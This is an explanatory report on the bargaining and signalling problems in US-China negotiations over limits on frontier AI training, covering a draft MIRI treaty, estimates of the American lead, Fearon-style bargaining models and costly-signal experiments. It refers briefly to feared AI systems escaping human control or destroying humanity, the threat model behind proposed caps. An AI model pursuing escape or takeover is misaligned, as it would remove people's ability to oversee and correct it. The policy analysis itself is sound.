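# Signalling and bargaining in international negotiations over limits on frontier AI

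## What would a limit on frontier AI restrict, and who would have to agree?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the training runs that produce them. A training limit caps, slows or stops training above a stated level of computing power or capability. Advocates of such limits fear that systems much stronger than today's could escape human control, help malicious groups build weapons or upset the balance between states. A country or company that limited itself alone would give up progress while its rivals carried on, so most proposals call for an agreement among rivals. The negotiators would have to find terms that every side prefers to no agreement (bargaining), and each would have to persuade the others that it will keep those terms (signalling).

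International training caps so far exist only in proposals. The US-China talks of late 2026 cover risks, incidents and unspecified "guardrails", and public sources show no training cap under discussion. The talks' American name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", comes from a White House statement reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

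### Ways to limit training

A modern AI system consists largely of numbers called parameters, with hundreds of billions or more in the biggest models. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The software makes a prediction from its training data, measures the error, slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers first pre-train a general model on very large datasets and then post-train it for particular skills, such as writing code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that defines training to include both stages. The definition excludes inference, which is running a finished model to answer questions and does not change the parameters.

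Proposed limits usually cap compute, the amount of computation used in a training run. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point, and they can estimate the total before a run starts from the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do. Such a capability threshold might forbid any model able to carry out a major cyberattack unaided, which would address the worry much more directly. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and by the time a test reveals a dangerous one, the model exists and regulators have to control its use as well. Compute is a proxy that regulators can calculate in advance, and frontier runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

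However, the relationship between training compute and capability changes over time. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore argues that even a cap below the size of today's usual training runs would not pause progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that fit under it. Finke also treats the cap as adjustable. Signatories could raise it in steps as they come to think development safer, though a high enough cap would be equivalent to having no agreement.

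A cap on chips limits hardware rather than training runs, by restricting how many chips anyone may own, gather in one place or manufacture. Its advantage is a longer breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons a limit needs to gain a decisive benefit from doing so. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that has to build its chip industry first might need a decade or more. The major drawback is that the same chips run the AI services people already use.

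A pause goes further than any of these by stopping frontier work altogether. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has good reason to think work can resume safely. They distinguish it from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments halt on demand. In a negotiation, a government that is unsure about the danger might help build the switch without promising to use it.

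A milder idea is "pacing", or slowing AI down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, separates restrictions on what goes into development (compute, or the use of AI to automate AI research) from delays in releasing finished models. Only restrictions on inputs slow the growth of capabilities, because a company that holds a model back for six months of safety tests may be training its successor during that time.

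### A draft agreement in full

The running example here is a complete draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its terms are severe because the institute's staff believe the present course of AI development is likely to end in human extinction. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI so cognitively superior to humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

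| Threshold | What it covers | What the parties must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Any larger training run | Report it beforehand and obtain approval |
| 10²³ FLOP | Any larger run of further training on an existing model | Prohibit it |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Any larger training run | Prohibit it |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Any larger cluster of AI chips | Keep it in a declared, monitored facility |

The proposed limits would restrict training at a scale developers have already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the 10²⁴ line by the middle of that year. Owners could keep running these models but could not retrain them heavily. The separate 10²³ line restricts retraining because many developers have published their models' parameters, and nobody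 can recall those copies. The draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a cap below the existing maximum.

The chip threshold is consistent with the compute thresholds. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI work, cost around $500,000 in 2025. At low numerical precision and half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, reaching 10²² FLOP in roughly a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore train small models, but a forbidden run would be too slow to be practical. Better algorithms would soon weaken this limit. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year for two more years, the same cluster would match the capability of today's 10²⁴ run in about 81 days. This is the argument for the draft's most contentious provision,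 a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI markedly more capable or cheaper to train, or AI chips more efficient.

The United States and China would form the Executive Council. Its decisions would require consensus, and either member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the scheme day to day. Other states would join as parties, and the council could later admit some of them as members. Each party would have 120 days to find, register and gather its larger chip clusters, would update the register every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Before a run in the monitored band, the developer would show its code and data and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Parties would accept continuous monitoring of how they use their chips and would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement. The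 council could also limit yearly chip production.

Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses and acknowledge the agreement's drawbacks: lost benefits from AI, openings for authoritarian abuse, leaks of sensitive information, losses for industry and investors, and the end of the American lead. They also concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist. A government less convinced of the danger would presumably want a higher cap and resist the research ban. The draft is still a useful example because it proposes specific numbers, which most calls for a slowdown do not.

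### Whose consent matters

The United States has the most to give up, because a common cap would idle much of its larger stock of compute and let others catch up. It would gain protection from dangers that its own companies might create, and assurance that a rival is not running a secret project. American officials tend to think about the loss first. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at "six to nine months" and concluded that every month counts (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

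An equal cap looks attractive to China in principle, because it would hold both sides to the same limit while China is behind and short of chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also presume approval for AI chip sales between parties, a large concession compared with current American export controls. But China would give up its chance to overtake and would have to admit foreign inspectors. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, also told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that Beijing naturally views American proposals for limits "as being a trap".

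The leading companies would not be parties to a treaty, but they own the chips, employ the researchers and know best what their systems can do. A limit would hurt their growth at a bad time for them. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as seeking trillion-dollar valuations on the stock market. Yet some of their leaders say they fear the technology but race to build it because others would build it anyway. A rule that bound every competitor would remove that reason. Chinese companies have less income at stake. According to 80,000 Hours, the six largest together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

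Some smaller places have disproportionate influence because they supply chips or the equipment to make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory that AI chips need. The governments that host these firms could make a limit enforceable, but the firms would lose sales if the parties capped production or closed markets to outsiders. Taiwan's participation would be difficult to arrange because Beijing claims the island and would be unlikely to accept it as a co-signatory. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in which Taiwan, though not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the inspecting agency.

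States that host data centres also matter, because a host that stayed outside an agreement could sell computing capacity to anyone wishing to escape it. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese companies already rent compute abroad. Under the draft, a host that stayed out would lose its supply of new AI chips, while one that joined would keep its business and accept monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, a US-China deal would hold only until the next-closest developer catches up, probably in a couple of years.

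### How large is the American lead?

Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models six to eight months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of 14. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that the gap could grow to as much as nine months. The true gap may already be wider than the public one, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months; the ChinaTalk analysis adds two months for this, as a personal estimate. (The four months that Epoch AI gives elsewhere is the lag of models with published parameters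 behind closed ones, wherever they come from.)

Some reports make the race look nearly even. In April, Caixin Global (2026) cited a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index, and in October analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The October figure compares scores on a single test, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. If scores on a test rise slowly, a few points can represent half a year of work, so a small score gap and a seven-month lag can both be correct. The lag in months is more useful to a negotiator who wants to know how long a country can safely slow down.

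Even an accurate estimate of how many months Chinese models are behind American ones applies only if nobody slows down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask how large the gap would be under a slowdown, since Chinese progress depends partly on American models, for example through distillation, the training of a model on another model's outputs. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American companies' sixteenfold advantage in compute should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this lead by about half. If that is right, a slowdown by American companies would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy. Scher and colleagues make the more common assumption that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The IFP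 estimate rests on little evidence, and the disagreement is unresolved.

### The terms of bargaining

Two bakeries on the same street can illustrate some terms from bargaining theory. Their owners, Rosa and Tom, each open on Sundays only because the other does, and they discuss closing. Rosa, who has the larger Sunday trade, will agree only if she may still open alone at least one Sunday a month. Tom would accept up to two. These limits are their reservation points, the worst terms each would accept rather than have no agreement, and the deals between them make up the bargaining range. Neither knows the other's limit, which is private information, something one party knows about its own abilities, beliefs or intentions and the others cannot observe.

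Rosa also wonders about Tom's hidden disposition, which theorists call his type. A restrained Tom would keep the bargain, while an opportunist would bake behind closed shutters and supply the cafés whenever that was profitable. His promise to stay shut is cheap talk, because he loses nothing by making or breaking it. If he leases his oven to someone else every Sunday for a year, he sends a costly signal, an act that conveys intention because it requires a sacrifice, here one that an opportunist would be reluctant to make. Rosa can also walk past and look for a light in the bakehouse, which is a form of verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Even an honest Tom may find in December that the Christmas trade is worth more than the deal. This is the commitment problem: a promise sincerely made today may not be in the promiser's interest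 to keep later.

With frontier AI, reservation points are hard to establish, even for the parties, because they depend on what each government expects to happen without a deal. Barnett and Scher consider three such futures: private companies racing under light regulation, a US government project to win the race, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in the first two and medium in the third. A government that thinks these ratings are too high has less to fear from walking away and will ask for more in return for accepting limits.

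Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that people in Washington had no clear answer when Qian asked them how large a US lead would be enough. Qian infers from American policy that the working answer is "the larger, the better". If Qian is right, the United States has no settled reservation point for a Chinese negotiator to discover.

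## When would both sides prefer a limit to racing, and why might they fail to agree?

Two rivals have a reason to agree on a training limit when racing would waste something they could otherwise share. The standard model of this problem comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war harms both sides. Whatever settlement a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and avoid the harm.

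Fearon imagines two states with $100 to divide. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth $30 to each side on average (half of $100, less $20), and any split that leaves both with more than $30 is better for both. More generally, let p be the probability that state A wins, and let c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> be the two states' costs of fighting as fractions of the prize. A accepts any share above p − c<sub>A</sub>, and B accepts any share for A below p + c<sub>B</sub>. The bargaining range between these two reservation points exists because fighting is costly. Fearon assumes that the states can divide the prize and that neither is risk-seeking.

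### A race with a risk of catastrophe

The main drawback of an AI race may be a danger that both sides share. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefits of frontier AI are worth 100, the winner of a race takes all of them, and the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Suppose also that racing carries a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing, and that a training limit cuts that chance to 5 per cent.

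Racing is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56 to the leader and 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24 to the follower. A limit is worth 95 to the two together, and they could divide this value through chip quotas, access to markets or shared use of AI systems. The leader accepts any share above 56/95, or about 0.59. The follower needs at least 24/95, so it accepts any split that gives the leader less than about 0.75. If the leader gets two-thirds, it receives about 63 and the follower about 32, and both do better than by racing.

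The width of this range depends only on the risk of catastrophe in a race (R) and under a limit (L). It is (R − L)/(1 − L), which here is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16. The odds of winning determine where the range lies, so a stronger leader can demand more, but they do not affect whether a deal is possible. A limit that removed no danger would leave nothing to bargain over. A limit also delays the benefits of AI, and if the delay reduced their value by more than about 16 per cent, these two parties would prefer to race.

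Lasting military superiority would be much harder to divide than money. Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that an indivisible prize does not rule out a deal in principle. The two states could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war and avoid the destruction, but nobody could make the loser respect the result.

### Optimism and disbelief

Mutual optimism, in which each side overrates its own chance of winning, can make a deal impossible. If the leader puts its chance at 0.8 and the follower puts its own at 0.4, the leader expects 64 from racing and the follower expects 32. Those add up to 96, but a limit offers only 95. The leader would insist on a share of more than 0.67 and the follower would concede less than 0.66, so no split satisfies both. With these risks, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to less than about 1.19. If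 racing carried a 50 per cent risk, the estimates could add up to almost 1.9, because a very dangerous race is a poor prospect even for a side that is confident of winning it.

The following table shows the different effect of not believing in the catastrophe. Both sides again agree that the leader wins with probability 0.7, but a side that does not believe in the danger puts the risk of catastrophe at zero with or without a limit.

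| Who believes in the danger | Leader accepts any share above | Follower accepts any leader's share below |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Only the leader | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Only the follower | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The two sides can still agree on a limit if only one of them fears a race, but that side has to make the concessions. A follower that fears a race must offer a leader that doubts the danger at least 70 per cent of the benefits, which is what the leader expects from racing. This deal would fail if the limit delayed the benefits enough to reduce their value by 5 per cent, because the leader would want more than the follower was willing to give. If instead the leader feared a race and the follower doubted the danger, a deal would survive a loss of up to about 11 per cent, because the leader has more to lose in a race and would concede more to avoid one.

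### Why the parties cannot simply compare notes

Two rational parties with the same evidence should estimate the same odds. Mutual optimism between rational parties must therefore come from private information, and they could remove it by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that they don't do so because each side also wants good terms, which gives it a motive to misrepresent its strength and its fears.

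He illustrates this with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it. An AI company that wanted to prove its lead would face a similar difficulty, because showing a rival its unreleased models and training methods would help the rival catch up.

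The two sides' fears are as hard to compare as their strengths. In the table, the side that seems unconcerned about catastrophe gets the better terms, so each has a reason to play down its worries. If both pretend not to believe in the danger, the leader claims to need at least 0.70 and the follower claims that it can concede no more than 0.70. Two frightened governments could then conclude that they have nothing to agree on. Fearon shows that when a government gives up nothing by making a statement, the listener does best to demand what it would have demanded without it. In July 1914 Russia warned that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders expected bluster and discounted the warning. Costly signals can be more informative, though in a crisis sending one (by mobilising troops, for instance) may itself make war more likely.

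A negotiator who cannot learn the other side's reservation point may rationally risk asking for too much. Suppose the leader can make one final offer and does not know whether the follower believes in the danger. If the leader asks for just under 0.70, any follower accepts and the leader gets about 66.5. If it asks for just under 0.75, a frightened follower accepts and the leader gets about 71, but a doubting follower refuses and the leader gets 56 from racing. Once the leader is more than 70 per cent sure that the follower is frightened, the higher demand gives it more on average. The leader would then knowingly accept up to a 30 per cent chance of a race that neither side wants.

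Better information can also make agreement less likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which kept making concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims and became more willing to fight as it grew surer of them. A government that learned that its rival was an opportunist would likewise have less reason to sign a limit.

### Shifting power

The other main cause of failure is the commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides know everything. In Powell's analysis, bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the stronger party would rather use its advantage now than accept the terms it will face later. For this to happen, the amount the rising side could secure by fighting must grow by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total on offer minus what the two sides together could secure by fighting today.

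In the AI example the surplus is 95 − 80 = 15. Suppose that a limit lets the follower catch up, so that its chance of winning a later race rises from 0.3 to 0.5. It could then expect 40 from racing instead of 24, a gain of 16. The follower would eventually demand at least 40, which leaves the leader no more than 55, and the leader can get 56 by racing today. The follower would gladly promise now never to ask for so much, but it has no way to bind itself. If its chance rose only to 0.45, it could demand 36, leaving up to 59 for the leader, and a deal would still be possible. (This assumes patient parties, for whom the benefits collected before the shift matter little.)

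The terms of a limit therefore affect whether anyone will sign it. An equal cap would shift the two sides' relative strength if it let Chinese companies catch up. A limit that kept relative strength roughly constant would avoid this, but the follower would have to accept its inferior position. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an interest in limiting or giving away some of its new strength, since this can persuade a declining rival not to attack. The European powers followed the same logic when they compensated one another after one of them gained territory.

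Shifting power may also push the follower to act early if the leader's advantage compounds, because the follower fears the terms it would have to accept later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's two causes to AI, finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state reaches superintelligence and attributes it mainly to the commitment problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) accept that governments might take extreme measures against a rival on the verge of overwhelming superiority. But they doubt that AI can confer such superiority, given nuclear weapons, and expect foreign governments to be unsure of it too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss the danger as science fiction. That complacency would make a preventive war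 less likely, but in the bargaining model it would also shrink the range of limits both sides would accept.

A commitment problem can also arise because whoever breaks a limit first gains an advantage. Suppose that a surprise breakout adds ten points to either side's chance of winning. The leader must then get at least 64 from the limit to keep to it, and the follower at least 32. These are the same demands as under mutual optimism, and they still cannot both be met, although neither side is mistaken here. Deals that both sides prefer to an open race still exist, but neither could trust the other to keep one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies chips that could enforce such agreements, concludes that the most stable agreement is the one that least increases the first defector's chance of winning.

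### A long future makes agreement harder to reach

States that expect to deal with each other for decades can punish cheating later, which ought to make cooperation easier. Fearon (1998) accepts this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, but argues that states have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and that the longer the deal will last, the more each side gains by holding out for better terms.

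His model has two stages. At first the states disagree over which of two deals to adopt, and each waits for the other to give way, though the lack of an agreement hurts both. Once one concedes, they enter a repeated game in which each could cheat. Cooperation survives if the states care enough about the future and detect cheating quickly enough, and if the short-run gain from cheating is small compared with what the cheater would lose if the agreement collapsed. Lopsided deals are harder to sustain between equals, because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to renege.

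Patience helps states enforce an agreement, but it also prolongs the bargaining that comes first. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more to a state than the worse one, and both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they take a year on average to agree and have a 63 per cent chance of settling within that year. If they discounted the future by only 5 per cent a year, the same formula would give an average of two years and a 39 per cent chance of agreement in the first. The result depends partly on states having only two deals to choose from. When they can offer any compromise, bargaining theory gives no clear answer, although long stand-offs remain possible.

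Governments that expected a training limit to fix their relative positions for decades would have good reason to fight over every chip quota. If they thought a catastrophe could happen soon, each month of delay would be risky, so they should settle faster. But the side with less to fear from delay can hold out longer, so the more frightened side would probably get worse terms.

A long future also no longer helps sustain an agreement if one betrayal can end the contest. In his earlier article, Fearon compares states with large first-strike advantages to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, since a dead opponent cannot retaliate. If breaking a training limit could bring permanent superiority, the threat of later punishment would do little to deter a violation.

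Fearon's two-stage model also predicts that leaders who think no agreement would be enforceable will discuss how to make monitoring feasible, sign vague framework agreements or not bargain at all. The vague US-China talks of 2026 fit this prediction, but they would look much the same if the two governments did not want a cap.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Much of the writing on AI races uses a simpler model, in which each side either races or holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The second name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each be tempted to chase a hare instead.

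Beliefs about the danger can change which of the two games the rivals are playing. In this example, two equally strong rivals compete for a prize worth 100. If both keep a limit, the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent and each expects 47.5. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, while a party that races alone wins with probability 0.9. The last column shows how sure a party must be that its rival will keep the limit before keeping it becomes the better choice.

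| Risk of catastrophe if anyone races | Both keep the limit | Race alone | Both race | Keep it alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 85.5 | 47.5 | 9.5 | No level is enough |
| 20% | 47.5 | 72 | 40 | 8 | No level is enough |
| 50% | 47.5 | 45 | 25 | 5 | 89% |
| 90% | 47.5 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 9% |

If the parties put the risk at 5 per cent, a limit removes no danger, so they gain nothing by agreeing. At 20 per cent they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 47 per cent they are in an assurance game, but a party that puts the risk at 50 per cent still needs to be very sure that its rival will comply. At 90 per cent it should keep the limit even if it thinks the rival will probably cheat. Barnett and Scher, who advocate a worldwide halt, belong near the bottom of the table, while an official who sees AI mainly as a contest for economic and military advantage belongs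 near the top.

Reducing the gain from racing alone has a similar effect to increasing the danger. With a 20 per cent risk, the dilemma becomes an assurance game once the lone racer's chance of winning falls below about 0.59. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives reasons why the gain may be small. Spies could steal a finished model and let adversaries keep pace, and China would probably notice that an American project was nearing superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also describes an assurance game, because it ranks mutual restraint above racing alone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system roughly as capable as people across most tasks. A more recent model, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), calculates how harmful racing must be before a pause serves each state's own interest.

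Analysts assume these payoffs rather than measuring them, so their choice of game largely reflects their opinion of the danger. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Fearon complained in 1998 that most of the work in such game-theoretic models goes into deciding what the parties prefer. He also objected that they reduce cooperation to a single option, whereas negotiators can write almost any treaty in many ways. A training limit could have a high or low threshold, with or without chip quotas and foreign inspectors, and the parties would disagree about each of these terms.

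If both governments clearly saw the danger as overwhelming, agreement might not be very difficult. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states in a pure assurance game would fail to coordinate, since they could just talk. Agreement is harder when one party puts the risk at 50 per cent and the other at 20. The second will race regardless, and if the first knows this, it does better to race too. A government that fears AI must therefore find out whether its rival does too, and the rival has reasons to hide the answer.

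### What the model leaves out

The model explains how a deal can fail but cannot predict whether it will. *War Is in the Error Term*, a critique of Fearon's article, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether any particular war breaks out. Similarly, negotiators might miss an available deal on AI, or reach one despite misunderstandings that seem serious enough in theory to prevent it.

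Real negotiations would involve more than two parties, and an outsider that kept training could take the prize from both signatories. If the limit in the first example gave an outsider a 15 per cent chance of doing so, the limit's value to the two parties would fall from 95 to about 81. They expect 80 from racing, so almost nothing would remain to share. This assumes that the outsider would have no chance in an open race. Even if the United States and China are far enough ahead for their agreement to come first, as defenders of two-party models can argue, they would still have to bring in or restrain everyone else, which would reduce what they can offer each other.

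Companies are another omission. Fearon treats each state as a single actor and acknowledges that leaders may start wars whose harm falls on other people. In an AI race, investors and executives might collect most of the gains while the public bears much of the risk. Powell shows that factions within a state can cause a conflict that a unified state would avoid, if they cannot trust one another to share the gains from peace. Patell and Guest defend the focus on governments because a government can buy what its companies build, may become more closely involved with them, and is likely to get the credit or blame for what they do. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as an extension of American state power. This is a good argument for treating a rival state's companies as part of its strength,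 but it does not show that the state's government could make them obey a limit.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of catastrophe. Parties that are rational in Fearon's strict sense disagree only because they have different information. But people who have read the same research on AI still disagree widely about the danger, which looks more like the honest confusion he sets aside as "bounded rationality". Sharing secret information would not resolve that kind of disagreement.

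A defender of the model can answer that a rough range for the risk may be enough, because negotiators only need to know whether the danger that a limit would remove outweighs the parties' combined optimism and the losses from delay. For the optimistic pair described earlier, who think their chances of winning are 0.8 and 0.4, a deal becomes possible once both put the risk of racing above about 21 per cent. Agreeing that the risk is at least 50 per cent would therefore be enough, but if their estimates run from 10 to 30 per cent, they cannot tell from the model whether a deal is possible.

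## What makes an offer of restraint believable?

A government that offers to limit its AI training has to convince its rival that it will keep the limit, but the rival knows that a government planning to cheat would make the same offer. Theorists call this task reassurance. It is the opposite of showing resolve, in which a state tries to prove that it would fight. An act that helps with one can harm the other, as when a country builds bomb shelters and makes its threats more believable but its promises of peace less believable.

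A rival can tell a restrained party from an opportunist by a signal that only the restrained party would send. If both would send it, the rival learns nothing from it, even if sending it required a large sacrifice.

### Why an expensive gesture may prove nothing

Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to a restrained party, because its rival then accepts a limit too and both are safer. Being trusted is worth 25 to an opportunist, because it can break the limit while its rival holds back. Without trust, both types get nothing. Suppose also that either type can try to win trust by spending money it can't recover, for instance on an international institute for AI safety.

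If the institute costs 8, a restrained party would pay for it and come out 2 ahead, while an opportunist would pay and come out 17 ahead. The opportunist would pay any price that the restrained party would. Only the opportunist would pay between 10 and 25, so a rival that knew these values should distrust a party that spent that much.

Offers of restraint are hard to believe because a state that plans to cheat has more to gain from being trusted than one that plans to comply. In a territorial dispute, by contrast, a state that is willing to fight usually values the land more than one that is bluffing and will spend more to keep it, so heavy spending can be good evidence of resolve.

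One solution is a sacrifice that hurts an opportunist more than a restrained party, as leasing out the Sunday oven would in the bakery example. A country could give up chips it would need for a forbidden training run. If a restrained party loses 4 by doing this and an opportunist loses 30, only the restrained party will do it, so the other side can tell them apart.

The other solution is a penalty that falls only on a party that breaks the limit. Assume that an opportunist that keeps the limit also gets 10. A penalty of 16 reduces its gain from cheating to 9, so it does better to comply. Any penalty above 15 has this effect, and it does not affect a restrained party, which would keep the limit anyway. The rival still cannot tell which type it faces, but this no longer matters because both types would comply.

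Changing what a party will do is therefore different from revealing what kind of party it is. Martin (2010) notes in *International Institutions* that scholars had often confused commitment with signalling. A large enough penalty can sometimes do both. Some opportunists might dislike a limit so much that they would prefer no deal to complying with it. A penalty of 16 would not stop such a party from signing and cheating, since it would still come out 9 ahead. A penalty above 25 would make it refuse to sign, so a signature would then be evidence of restraint.

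The penalty needed to deter cheating also depends on the chance of detection. If a breach has only an even chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed 30. If inspectors sometimes make mistakes, an honest party also risks a penalty of that size. With a 5 per cent chance of a false conviction, a restrained party would lose 1.5 on average, out of the 10 it hoped to gain.

### Four kinds of cost

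*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, the political damage they would suffer for going back on a public commitment. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that these costs differ both in when the sender incurs them and in whether their size depends on what the sender does later. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of cost. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, applies all four to AI.

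| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk cost | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment cost | Later | None | Continued accounting for the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | At once | It recovers some or all of the cost | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

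The penalty in the example above ties a government's hands, provided that somebody will impose it. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying hands carries a greater risk of war because a leader who has made a public threat finds it hard to back down. With a public promise of restraint, the risk is instead that the government may be slow to respond when its rival exceeds the limit, so it would probably want to make its promise conditional on the rival's compliance.

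Instalment costs can work even less well than sunk costs. Suppose a monitoring office costs 2 a year to run for four years. A restrained party pays the full 8, but an opportunist that plans to cheat after two years and then stop paying gets the same trust for 4. Quek recognises this problem and suggests that some instalments need a separate commitment to back them up. Instalments do, however, give a rival fresh evidence every year, because it can watch whether the payments continue.

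Quek's examples of reducible costs come from preparations for war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. The evacuation had an immediate cost, but it would have reduced American losses if fighting broke out, so it made his threat more credible. Reassurance requires the reverse, a payment that the sender recovers by staying peaceful. A deposit of 16 that a party gets back only by keeping the limit would deter the opportunist in the example, as long as the deposit stays in place while cheating remains tempting.

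Some of CSET's examples are weak evidence of restraint on training. A company that wanted to race would also benefit from interpretable models, and it could use a large testing facility to improve its next system. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a study of how developers can show good intentions, calls this problem "fakeability" and asks how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it is supposed to indicate. A public register of chips is hard to fake only if someone can check that it is complete, so accepting inspection can itself be a signal.

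### How people respond to costly signals

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The description of the threat included one of the four kinds of cost, at a level of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

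| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs raised the average rating by 0.85 points and high reducible costs raised it by 1.84. The increase for tying hands was smaller but also statistically significant, while the increase for instalments was not significant. A low cost made a difference only when it was reducible. With the other three kinds, the low-cost threat was rated slightly below the free one, though these differences could be due to chance. Quek takes the result as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve.

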